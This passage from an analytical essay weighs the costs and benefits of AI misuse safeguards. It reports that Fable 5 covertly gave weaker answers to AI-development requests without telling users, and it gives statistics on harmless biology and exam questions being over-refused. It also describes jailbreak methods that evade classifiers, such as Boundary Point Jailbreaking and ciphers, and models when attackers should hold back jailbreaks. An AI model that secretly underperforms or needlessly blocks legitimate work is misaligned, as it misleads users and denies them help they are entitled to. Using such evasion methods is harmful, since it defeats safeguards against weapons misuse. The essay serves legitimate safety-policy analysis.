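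### Does a jailbroken model still work well?

A breached safeguard can still reduce harm if the jailbreak makes the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested this in a trial with 24 novices who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight used only internet search, eight used a model without safeguards, and eight used a protected model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak.

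The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the one with internet search, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. In the uplift model's terms, these novices were roughly at the baseline even after getting past the safeguards.

The trial's groups of eight were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and graders judged written plans, not laboratory work. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks damage a model's abilities as much.

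The chemical weapons contest gives weaker evidence of the same effect. Averaged over the eight questions, jailbroken answers contained about 30% fewer of the details graders looked for than answers from an unprotected model. But contestants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass, so many could probably have got better answers.

Earlier research found that complex jailbreaks make a model less capable, because it has to deal with a disguise as well as the question. This loss is called the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. It measured the loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, but the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Much of the difference seems to arise because stronger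 models are better at decoding disguised questions.

Attackers used to face a trade-off, because the complex ciphers that got past Anthropic's classifiers most often also made the models lose about a third of their ability. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking largely avoids this trade-off. On the three models the classifiers protected, 92% to 100% of its attempts got past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. Zhu and colleagues also found that making the attack better at evading the classifiers didn't make the answers worse.

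The size of the tax matters a lot in the worked example. If a third of the jailbroken answers were useless and the attacker had to replace them, the project would take about 50% longer and the uplift would disappear. If only 7.7% were useless, the uplift would be about \$10 million, not far below the \$14 million for perfect answers. Both estimates also assume that the attacker can recognise a bad answer, which a novice often can't.

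These findings are compatible with the novice trial. Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and counted the best result from ten ways of asking each one, while the novices had to produce a long plan themselves. Jailbreaks seem to reduce performance more on tasks that require more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards lost 40% of its ability when jailbroken. But the loss of ability from jailbreaking shrinks as models improve, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it in safety cases. Unless a developer has tested the specific jailbreak on the specific model, it should probably assume that a breached safeguard gives no further protection.

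### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, a developer may need to judge how serious it is without running a full uplift model. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for this purpose when it made Claude Fable 5 available again. The scale gives each jailbreak a score on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Damage or attacker's cost? |
|---|---|---|
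| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Damage |
| Breadth | How many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Mainly damage |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Attacker's cost |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Attacker's cost |

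Breadth also affects cost, because an attacker who can use one jailbreak for many tasks has to find it only once.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain automatically gets CJS-0.

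Adding the scores has some justification, because risk models multiply their factors and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. If each extra point on any axis made the danger about three times as great, the sum would rank jailbreaks correctly. But Anthropic doesn't show that the points have equal effects, and calls the scale an early draft. A sum also can't represent the cut-off in an attacker-defender model, where nobody uses a jailbreak that takes more effort or money than the attack is worth, however much damage it could do.

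Capability gain depends on what else attackers can use. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious weakness in widely used software. In December 2021, when nobody else had a tool that could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Similarly, a jailbreak becomes less severe once an openly available model can do the same work.

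The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. Developers can't use it to calculate the dollar value of a fix, because it doesn't estimate how many people would use the jailbreak or how much damage each would do.

### Harm avoided per dollar

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, do put a dollar value on safeguards, for the simpler problem of protecting a company's data. They built a question-answering system on a small DeepSeek model, gave it a collection of invented names and social security numbers, and ran five types of automated attack. For each safeguard they calculated

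$$\text{return on control}=\frac{\text{expected loss without it}-\text{expected loss with it}}{\text{cost of the safeguard}}$$

A result above 1 means that the safeguard saves more than it costs.

In the test for leaked personal data, all 50 attacks on the unprotected system succeeded. To avoid treating success as certain after only 50 attempts, Moulton and colleagues estimated its chance as $(s+1)/(n+2)$ for $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, which gives $51/52$, or 98%. They assumed that a leak would cost between \$5,000 and \$500,000, with \$50,000 most likely, which gives an average of \$185,000 and an expected loss of about \$181,000. A filter that removed names and numbers from retrieved documents stopped all 50 attacks, which lowers the estimated chance to $1/52$ and the expected loss to about \$3,600.

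The next table adds up the results for all five types of attack.

| Safeguard | Expected loss | Return on control |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$313,712 | |
| Blocking access to the personal data | \$18,966 | 9.83 |
| Removing personal details from documents | \$134,425 | 5.97 |
| Checking the model's answers against rules | \$312,256 | 0.05 |

Moulton and colleagues assumed that each safeguard costs \$30,000 a year, so the ranking reflects only how much loss each one prevents. If the true cost were \$300,000, the returns would be 0.98, 0.60 and 0.005, and none would be worth buying. If it were \$3,000, checking answers would still return only 0.49. The evidence against checking answers is therefore fairly strong for this system and this set of rules, but the case for the other two safeguards depends on their unmeasured cost.

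The calculation also compares a yearly cost with the loss from a single attack of each type. A company that faced ten attacks of each type a year would get ten times the return. The success rates come from standard automated attacks, so they may understate how often an attacker who studies the new safeguard would succeed.

### How much do the weakest inputs matter?

The uplift model has the same problem on a larger scale, because red-teamers can measure only some of its inputs. The table shows what happens to the \$14 million uplift in the worked example when one input at a time changes tenfold.

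| Input | Main source | Uplift if ten times lower | Uplift if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Expert judgement | \$1.4 million | \$139 million |
| Damage per success | Past cases and expert judgement | \$1.4 million | \$139 million |
| Number of nine-month attackers | Expert judgement | \$5 million | \$103 million |
| Chance of success with other tools | Expert judgement, helped by trials | \$24 million | \$0 |
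| Time to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurement | \$147 million | \$0 |

A tenfold change in the wrong direction in any one of the five inputs raises the uplift above the \$20 million threshold and reverses the decision to release. The number of attempts is probably the least reliable input, since very few people have ever tried to cause mass casualties with an AI model's help. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms.

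Trials can improve some of the estimates. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex task, using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. Such trials show how much a model helps with one step, but experts still have to judge how that help changes the chance of completing a whole attack.

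A developer can compare two safeguards against the same threat without knowing the weakest inputs, the number of attempts and the damage per success. Both multiply every result equally, so in the worked example the safeguards remove 94% of the uplift whatever those two numbers are. The developer does need both numbers to divide a budget between different threats, such as biological weapons and fraud, or to decide how much to spend in total.

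Researchers have made rough estimates of the harm AI misuse could cause. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, equivalent to about \$100 billion.

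Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the true number were a tenth of that, the expected cost would still be about \$10 billion a year. Even that could justify substantial spending on safeguards, provided that attackers can't get the same help elsewhere.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* breaks the risk down into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. It estimates that worms that destroy data would plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits. In a pilot survey, experts and forecasters estimated that total expected damage would be two to five times higher if this capability became widely available. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, so respondents were judging a capability they had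 not yet seen.

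## What does hardening cost the developer and its legitimate users?

Attacker-defender models represent all the burdens of protection as a single number, the defender's spending $d$. For an AI developer, that number includes the staff who build safeguards, the computation to run them, the harmless requests the safeguards block, the customers who leave, and the delays to security and biology researchers who use the model to prevent harm. The developer pays for the staff and computation. Users bear most of the other burdens, which affect the developer only if users complain or leave.

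A developer that ignores how blocking affects legitimate users will therefore tend to block too much. If it also ignores the harm misuse does to others, it will tend to protect too little. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### When does a stricter safeguard pay?

Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious and a safeguard blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block about 100 harmless ones, while the developer receives a single malicious one. If a share $m$ of requests is malicious and the safeguard blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the number of false positives for each malicious request received is

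$$\frac{f(1-m)}{m}\approx\frac{f}{m}$$

Even if this safeguard caught every malicious request, only about one in 101 blocked requests would be malicious. A developer that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly suspend innocent people.

Making the safeguard stricter pays when

$$\Delta H>c\,\Delta F$$

where $\Delta H$ is the extra harm avoided, $\Delta F$ is the number of added false positives and $c$ is the average cost of each. Any extra staff and computation belong on the right-hand side too.

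Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a month, and a stricter setting raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15%. That adds 50,000 false positives, which at \$2 each cost \$100,000. If one request in 100,000 is malicious, and the stricter setting blocks another 5% of those 1,000 requests, it blocks 50 more. To break even, those blocks have to prevent an average of \$2,000 of harm each, which is a lot for spam but very little for help with a biological weapon. If the senders of 40 of the 50 requests get the same help by rewording them or using another model, the other 10 blocks have to prevent an average of \$10,000 each.

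Refusals harm some users much more than others, which the average cost $c$ doesn't show. Blocking a homework question wastes a minute, but blocking a defender's request during a cyberattack can give the attacker more time. Cisco Talos, a security research group, calls this the "safety penalty" on defenders. It cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where having to switch models after a refusal delayed the response to the attack.

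A developer can lower $c$ by passing a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 93.2% when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.6% when every block counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 recovered most of the loss on these questions, but a weaker model may recover less on long or difficult tasks.

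### What does a safety margin achieve?

A safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks in case some harmful ones look like them. A wider margin blocks the same harmless requests whatever the threat, but its benefit to the developer depends on whether the threat adapts.

When faults are random, a wider margin prevents a fraction of the failures. If a classifier misses 10% of a model's accidental harmful answers and a wider margin lowers that to 5%, half as many reach users. The developer can estimate this reduction from ordinary traffic and use it directly in the break-even condition.

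An adaptive attacker rewrites a blocked request until some version gets through. The margin makes working versions rarer, which raises the breaking cost. In the earlier example with invented prices, one candidate jailbreak in 200 worked and finding one cost \$153. If a wider margin means that only one in 2,000 works, the cost rises to \$1,530. An attacker who expects to make \$1,000 gives up, but one who expects to make \$10,000 keeps going. The same margin can therefore stop nearly all attackers or hardly any, depending on what success is worth to them. Those who continue must send about ten times as many failed requests, which gives monitoring more chances to catch them.

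Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes another benefit of the margin. A minor jailbreak may get past the classifiers only for requests inside the margin, so the attacker gets help with something that was probably harmless.

A developer can also raise the breaking cost by charging for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This costs someone searching for a jailbreak much more than an ordinary user, because they pay for thousands of blocked requests rather than a few. Anthropic charges only in the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, so it charges for biology blocks but not cybersecurity ones. Legitimate users still pay for some of the classifier's mistakes, and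 an attacker with stolen access doesn't pay at all.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much wider safety margin than it had used in any earlier launch. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of approved security partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It didn't publish how many people that was, but it gave up whatever work they would otherwise have done.

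Users complained almost at once. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the model was refusing harmless questions. Others objected to a hidden safeguard. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that when the model detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected only 0.03% of traffic, but it apologised and made the limits visible. The backlash was large for so little traffic, probably because a hidden restriction gives every user a reason to doubt the answers they get.

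The safeguards also showed early signs of weakness. The well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had broken the model on launch day. Anthropic replied that he had only talked the model out of its own refusals and that the separate classifiers had held, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The UK's AI Security Institute made more progress. Its red-team lead, Xander Davies, said the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours, and two days later could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

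### Why did Anthropic suspend it?

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave US officials a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the formal order at 5:21 p.m. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models under export controls, even those working for Anthropic in the United States. The company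 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The government's side comes mostly from unnamed sources. One told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official said other models were not a similar threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

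Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

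Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so her involvement wasn't entirely independent, but she was judging its contents as a specialist. She and others signed an open letter arguing that a patch would make the model less useful for defence, according to SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns*.

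The two sides were partly judging different things. If Anthropic's tests are right, the outputs in the report gave attackers almost nothing new and would fall at the lowest level of the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that the company published afterwards. But an official could reasonably worry about what attackers might get from the next bypass, since the model behind the safeguards was much more capable than its competitors. The AI Security Institute's progress from single answers to several steps of an attack made that worry more plausible. According to SiliconANGLE, it was unclear whether the institute's work had influenced the order.

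### Was the fix worth its cost?

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says researchers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its account of the report also implies that the fix prevented almost no direct harm, because attackers could get the same outputs from weaker models. If so, the added false positives outweigh the harm prevented, and the fix fails the break-even condition. It might still meet that condition if it also made more serious jailbreaks harder to find, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence of that.

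For Anthropic, the fix was worthwhile, since the alternative was to keep its best public model off the market. In the allocation models, the suspension would count towards the defender's loss $L$, but this loss depended on how officials judged a jailbreak and did not require an attacker to do any damage. One person told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Developers who expect such orders have a reason to spend more on hardening against bypasses that might alarm officials, including some that attackers would gain little from.

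### What share of sessions did the safeguards divert?

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but other figures are higher. AI Catalog cites a report in The Decoder that the filters blocked about 9% of all requests. In seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent user reports that the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions. The next table adds results from outside testing organisations, collected in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

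| Who measured or reported it | What they counted | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with at least one diverted request | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| The Decoder | All requests | About 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| seconds0 | Harmless exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

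Most of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things. Test sets contain far more science than ordinary use does, so they trigger the biology classifier more often. The block rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If a session has 20 requests and each has the same independent chance of being blocked, a 5% chance of at least one block per session implies a rate of only 0.26% per request.

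The Decoder's 9% figure is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. At that rate, about 85% of 20-request sessions would contain a block, unless the blocks were concentrated in a small number of sessions. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, so The Decoder's figure may have come from that test rather than ordinary traffic. Anthropic's figure is probably the best guide to typical use, although it comes from the company's own early data.

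Only seconds0's test directly measures false positives, because all its questions were harmless. The other figures include requests that Anthropic meant to block.

### Blocking almost all of biology

The margin affected legitimate users most in biology. In seconds0's test, the classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 virology questions. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The samples are small, but 15 out of 15 would be unlikely if the true blocking rate were below about 80%.

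Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let people in other fields use Fable 5 sooner, but biologists had to use a weaker model.

On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that reduced biology diversions by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology, but the safeguards still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later said the 85% reduction applied only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, so the improvement for researchers was probably much smaller.

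Cybersecurity safeguards became less intrusive too. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, which was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Fable 5.1 still diverted requests to write exploits.

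A margin can therefore produce fewer false positives as classifiers improve, but a more capable model can require a wider margin, which produces more. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, though its new safeguards still produced fewer false positives overall than Fable 5's had at launch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model's safeguards also send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models.

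### How classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's research on classifiers gives the clearest figures for how the burden of hardening can fall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on artificial examples written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, designed to block help with chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. A developer that spends \$100 million a year on running a model would pay another \$23.7 million a year for that computation.

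Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor. Instead of applying an expensive classifier to everything, it first uses a probe, a very cheap check on the model's internal calculations, and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. If the cheap check costs a share $k$ of the expensive one and passes on a share $e$ of traffic, the cost relative to checking everything is

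$$k+e$$

An intermediate design used a smaller classifier for the first check, with $k$ about one-third and $e$ about 10%, for a total of 43%. The probe uses almost no computation and sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second check, so the total falls to about 5.5%, an eighth of the intermediate design's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of about 1% of the model's computation, or \$1 million a year in the example.

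The new system blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic, only about a third less than the 0.073% that the older design blocked in Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison. Anthropic presents the result as an 87% improvement, measured against the original 0.38%. Two intermediate designs blocked fewer requests, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but used far more computation than the final one.

The evidence for better protection is also fairly weak, much weaker than the evidence for the large saving in computation. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in 198,000. If the new system were no stronger than the old one, they would have found about 3.7 on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

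These classifiers target a narrow set of weapons topics, and Fable 5's safeguards cover much more, so the figures don't show how large the burden of protecting a whole model is. They do show that better engineering can reduce the burden of hardening without an obvious loss of protection. A developer could keep that reduction or use it to cover more topics.

### Can vetted access reduce the cost?

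A developer can keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic does this with the Mythos models, which it offers through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has the stricter public safeguards. It scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

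Vetting helps most when a few users bear most of the cost. Suppose a safeguard produces 10,000 false positives a month. Of these, 9,000 cost casual users \$1 each and 1,000 cost professionals \$50 each, for a total of \$59,000. If vetting prevents 80% of the professionals' false positives, the total falls to \$19,000. The safeguard then has to prevent only about a third as much harm to break even, and the developer can keep a wide margin for everyone else. Vetting is worthwhile if the cost of running the programme plus the expected harm from misuse of vetted accounts is less than \$40,000 a month.

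That risk grows as more organisations join the programme. If 500 organisations have access and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker in, there is a 39% chance that at least one does in a given year. An adaptive attacker would look for the organisation with the weakest security, so the true risk could be higher. Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to users it knows are legitimate.

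Checking users can also limit the disruption from a government order. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for American users. But monitoring and identity checks also have drawbacks. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, and acknowledged that this caused real problems with customers. The organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests declined to run its verified evaluations under those terms because it didn't want to hand over its private questions.

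Few people have benefited from vetting so far. When Fable 5.1 launched, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Vetting also does little for someone who only realises they need it in an emergency. A hospital under attack can't wait for a developer to approve its application, so it would need to have applied in advance or have another model ready.

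## Is it better to harden before release or to patch after an attack?

In the models so far, each side acts only once. The defender pays for protection, then the attacker responds. An AI developer that runs its own model can keep updating its defenses, for example by retraining a classifier the week after a jailbreak appears. It may therefore do better to fix weaknesses as attackers reveal them than to pay in advance for protection against attacks that never come. But attackers can also wait, and someone who finds a good jailbreak today may save it for a more capable model.

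### Letting attacks reveal the weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of repeated defence the "iterated weakest link". A defender faces a list of possible attacks, each of which needs a separate defence, and decides in each round which defences to buy. The defender knows what every defence costs, but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest attack that still works, provided it is profitable.

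Their example has 25 possible attacks. The expected cost to the attacker is \$15,000 for the cheapest and rises by \$1,000 with each one after that. Each successful attack costs the defender \$25,000, on an asset worth \$1 million. A defender with no uncertainty should buy 11 defences, which stop every attack costing up to \$25,000. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the other 14 attacks aren't worth carrying out because each costs more than it gains.

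The table compares a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, one chance to buy | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

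If a defender can buy defences only once, it adds a twelfth as insurance when it is slightly uncertain. When it is very uncertain, it buys none because it can't tell which attacks are cheap to carry out. If it can patch later, defence is worthwhile again even when uncertainty is high.

At an uncertainty of 1, the defender that can patch suffers more attacks but gets a better return on security spending, 52.8% instead of 31.2%, because it wastes less on defences that no attacker would have tested. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches result from sensible spending rather than negligence.

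Payment cards are a real-world example. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the card rose sharply. The banks had expected some of this, but criminals switched faster than they anticipated. Many banks then began to issue card readers for online payments.

Böhme and Moore find that large up-front costs raise the amount of protection a moderately uncertain defender should buy before the first attack. They count only the defender's own losses. Most victims of AI misuse are outsiders, so waiting for attacks will usually look less harmful to a developer than it is for everyone else.

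A defender can also reduce its uncertainty before an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds spending before release to the iterated weakest link. Through this spending, the defender learns more about its vulnerabilities and raises the attacker's costs, much as a developer does by red-teaming and repairing an AI model. In the table, reducing the uncertainty from 4 to 1 cuts the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7% to 6.1%, even for a defender who can patch later.

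### Can a defender learn everything from attacks?

Böhme and Moore's defender has a complete list of possible attacks, but the defender in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) starts with no list and discovers a route into the system only when an attacker uses it. This defender has a fixed budget. After each attack, it moves some of the budget towards the routes just used, with more going to those where a dollar adds most to the attacker's costs. Routes that attackers ignore gradually lose money. The attacker sees the current allocation before every attack.

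Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance but has to commit to a fixed plan. They prove that the attacker's average profit against the learner approaches the average profit against the best fixed plan. If there are $k$ routes, all equally easy to defend, then after $n$ attacks the difference is at most

$$B\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}+\frac{\ln k+1}{n}\right)$$

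where $B$ is the cost that the whole budget would impose on the attacker if the defender spent it all on one route. With ten routes, the difference is at most 14% of $B$ after 100 attacks and 3.7% after 1,000.

The learner succeeds because it shifts its budget gradually and remembers earlier attacks. The analysts in the fraud and hacking example, who moved the entire budget after every attack, never settled on a good split. Barth and colleagues advise security managers to consider all previous attacks, giving less weight to older ones, and not to overreact to the latest.

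A learner can even beat a planner who misjudges what attackers want. Suppose only one of ten routes leads to anything valuable, and the defender can't tell which. A planner would spend a tenth of the budget on each route, so the attacker's return would be ten times what it would be if the defender had known which one mattered. A learner would soon find out which route is valuable by seeing where attackers go. This is consistent with the earlier result that a defender usually gains by moving first, because the learner still moves first in every round.

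However, the guarantee can require a very large number of attacks before it applies. Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return per dollar spent. In the ten-route example, their formula requires about 2.4 million attacks to ensure that this return is within 10% of what the best fixed plan would allow. That is a worst case, and learning may be much faster in practice. But while a developer could plausibly see millions of attempts at fraud or spam, it will never see that many serious attempts to build a biological weapon.

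The result also holds only if the defender can see how each attack worked and can move money between defences without penalty. Developers miss some misuse altogether. They can move engineers between classifiers fairly easily, but an expert on fraud can't replace an expert on viruses. Barth and colleagues measure what the attacker earns rather than what the victims lose, so their result applies less well to attackers who want to cause destruction.

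### When one breach is too many

Both models assume that the defender survives each attack and can learn from it. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that a reactive approach does not suit catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no "next round" in which to use the lesson.

Suppose a developer knows that three of ten possible weaknesses in its safeguards are real, but not which three. Each costs \$1 million to fix, before or after release. Fixing all ten in advance costs \$10 million. Waiting for attackers to find the real ones costs \$3 million in repairs plus three times the loss $L$ from an attack, so waiting is cheaper if $L$ is below about \$2.3 million. Many kinds of fraud would cause losses below that level. But if an attack would do \$1 billion of damage, fixing all ten is worthwhile even if the chance of one such attack ever happening is only 2%.

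This calculation also assumes that the developer notices every attack immediately. If it notices only one in four, attackers will use each weakness four times on average before the developer fixes it, and waiting is cheaper only if $L$ is below about \$580,000. Better testing before release also weakens the case for waiting. If a \$2 million red-team exercise could identify the three real weaknesses, finding and fixing them in advance would cost \$5 million, and waiting would be cheaper only if $L$ were below about \$670,000.

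A developer that can't find every weakness before release can block too much at first and relax the restrictions later, as Anthropic did with biology questions on Fable 5. It then learns from users' complaints rather than from breaches. Developers of open-weight models can do much less to correct mistakes after release.

### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

A developer can't learn from an attack that hasn't happened. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that some attackers may hold back their strongest jailbreaks until models become more useful to them. It describes the choice with a simple model.

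An unused jailbreak may stop working because the developer improves its safeguards, because someone else finds and reports it, or because it fails on the next model. Suppose the chance that it still works halves every $h$ months. Meanwhile models improve, with their capability doubling every $T$ months, and each doubling adds one unit to the value of misuse. A jailbreak that would bring in \$100 today would bring in \$200 after one doubling and \$300 after two. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of waiting $t$ months is

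$$U(t)=2^{-t/h}\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

After $t$ months, better models are raising this value by a fraction $1/(T+t)$ per month, while the risk that the jailbreak stops working is lowering it by $(\ln 2)/h$. The attacker should wait until the two are equal, which gives

$$t^*=\frac{h}{\ln 2}-T$$

or zero if this is negative. The essay uses 4.3 months for $T$. The next table shows the results for several half-lives.

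| Half-life $h$ | Best wait | Chance the jailbreak still works | Expected value, if using it now is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under a day | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

The attacker should use the jailbreak at once if its half-life is below about 3 months. If the half-life is a year, waiting 13 months is worth it, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then.

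The doubling time of 4.3 months comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161 days. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days over the whole period from 2019. With a half-life of 12 months, those two doubling times give waits of 14.4 and 10.9 months, so the choice between them matters less than a modest error in the half-life.

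Later work doesn't provide a clear replacement for the 4.3-month doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human working times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, which would alter the attacker's wait by about two weeks at most. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The doubling time for the newest models could therefore be quite different.

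### Does misuse become steadily more valuable?

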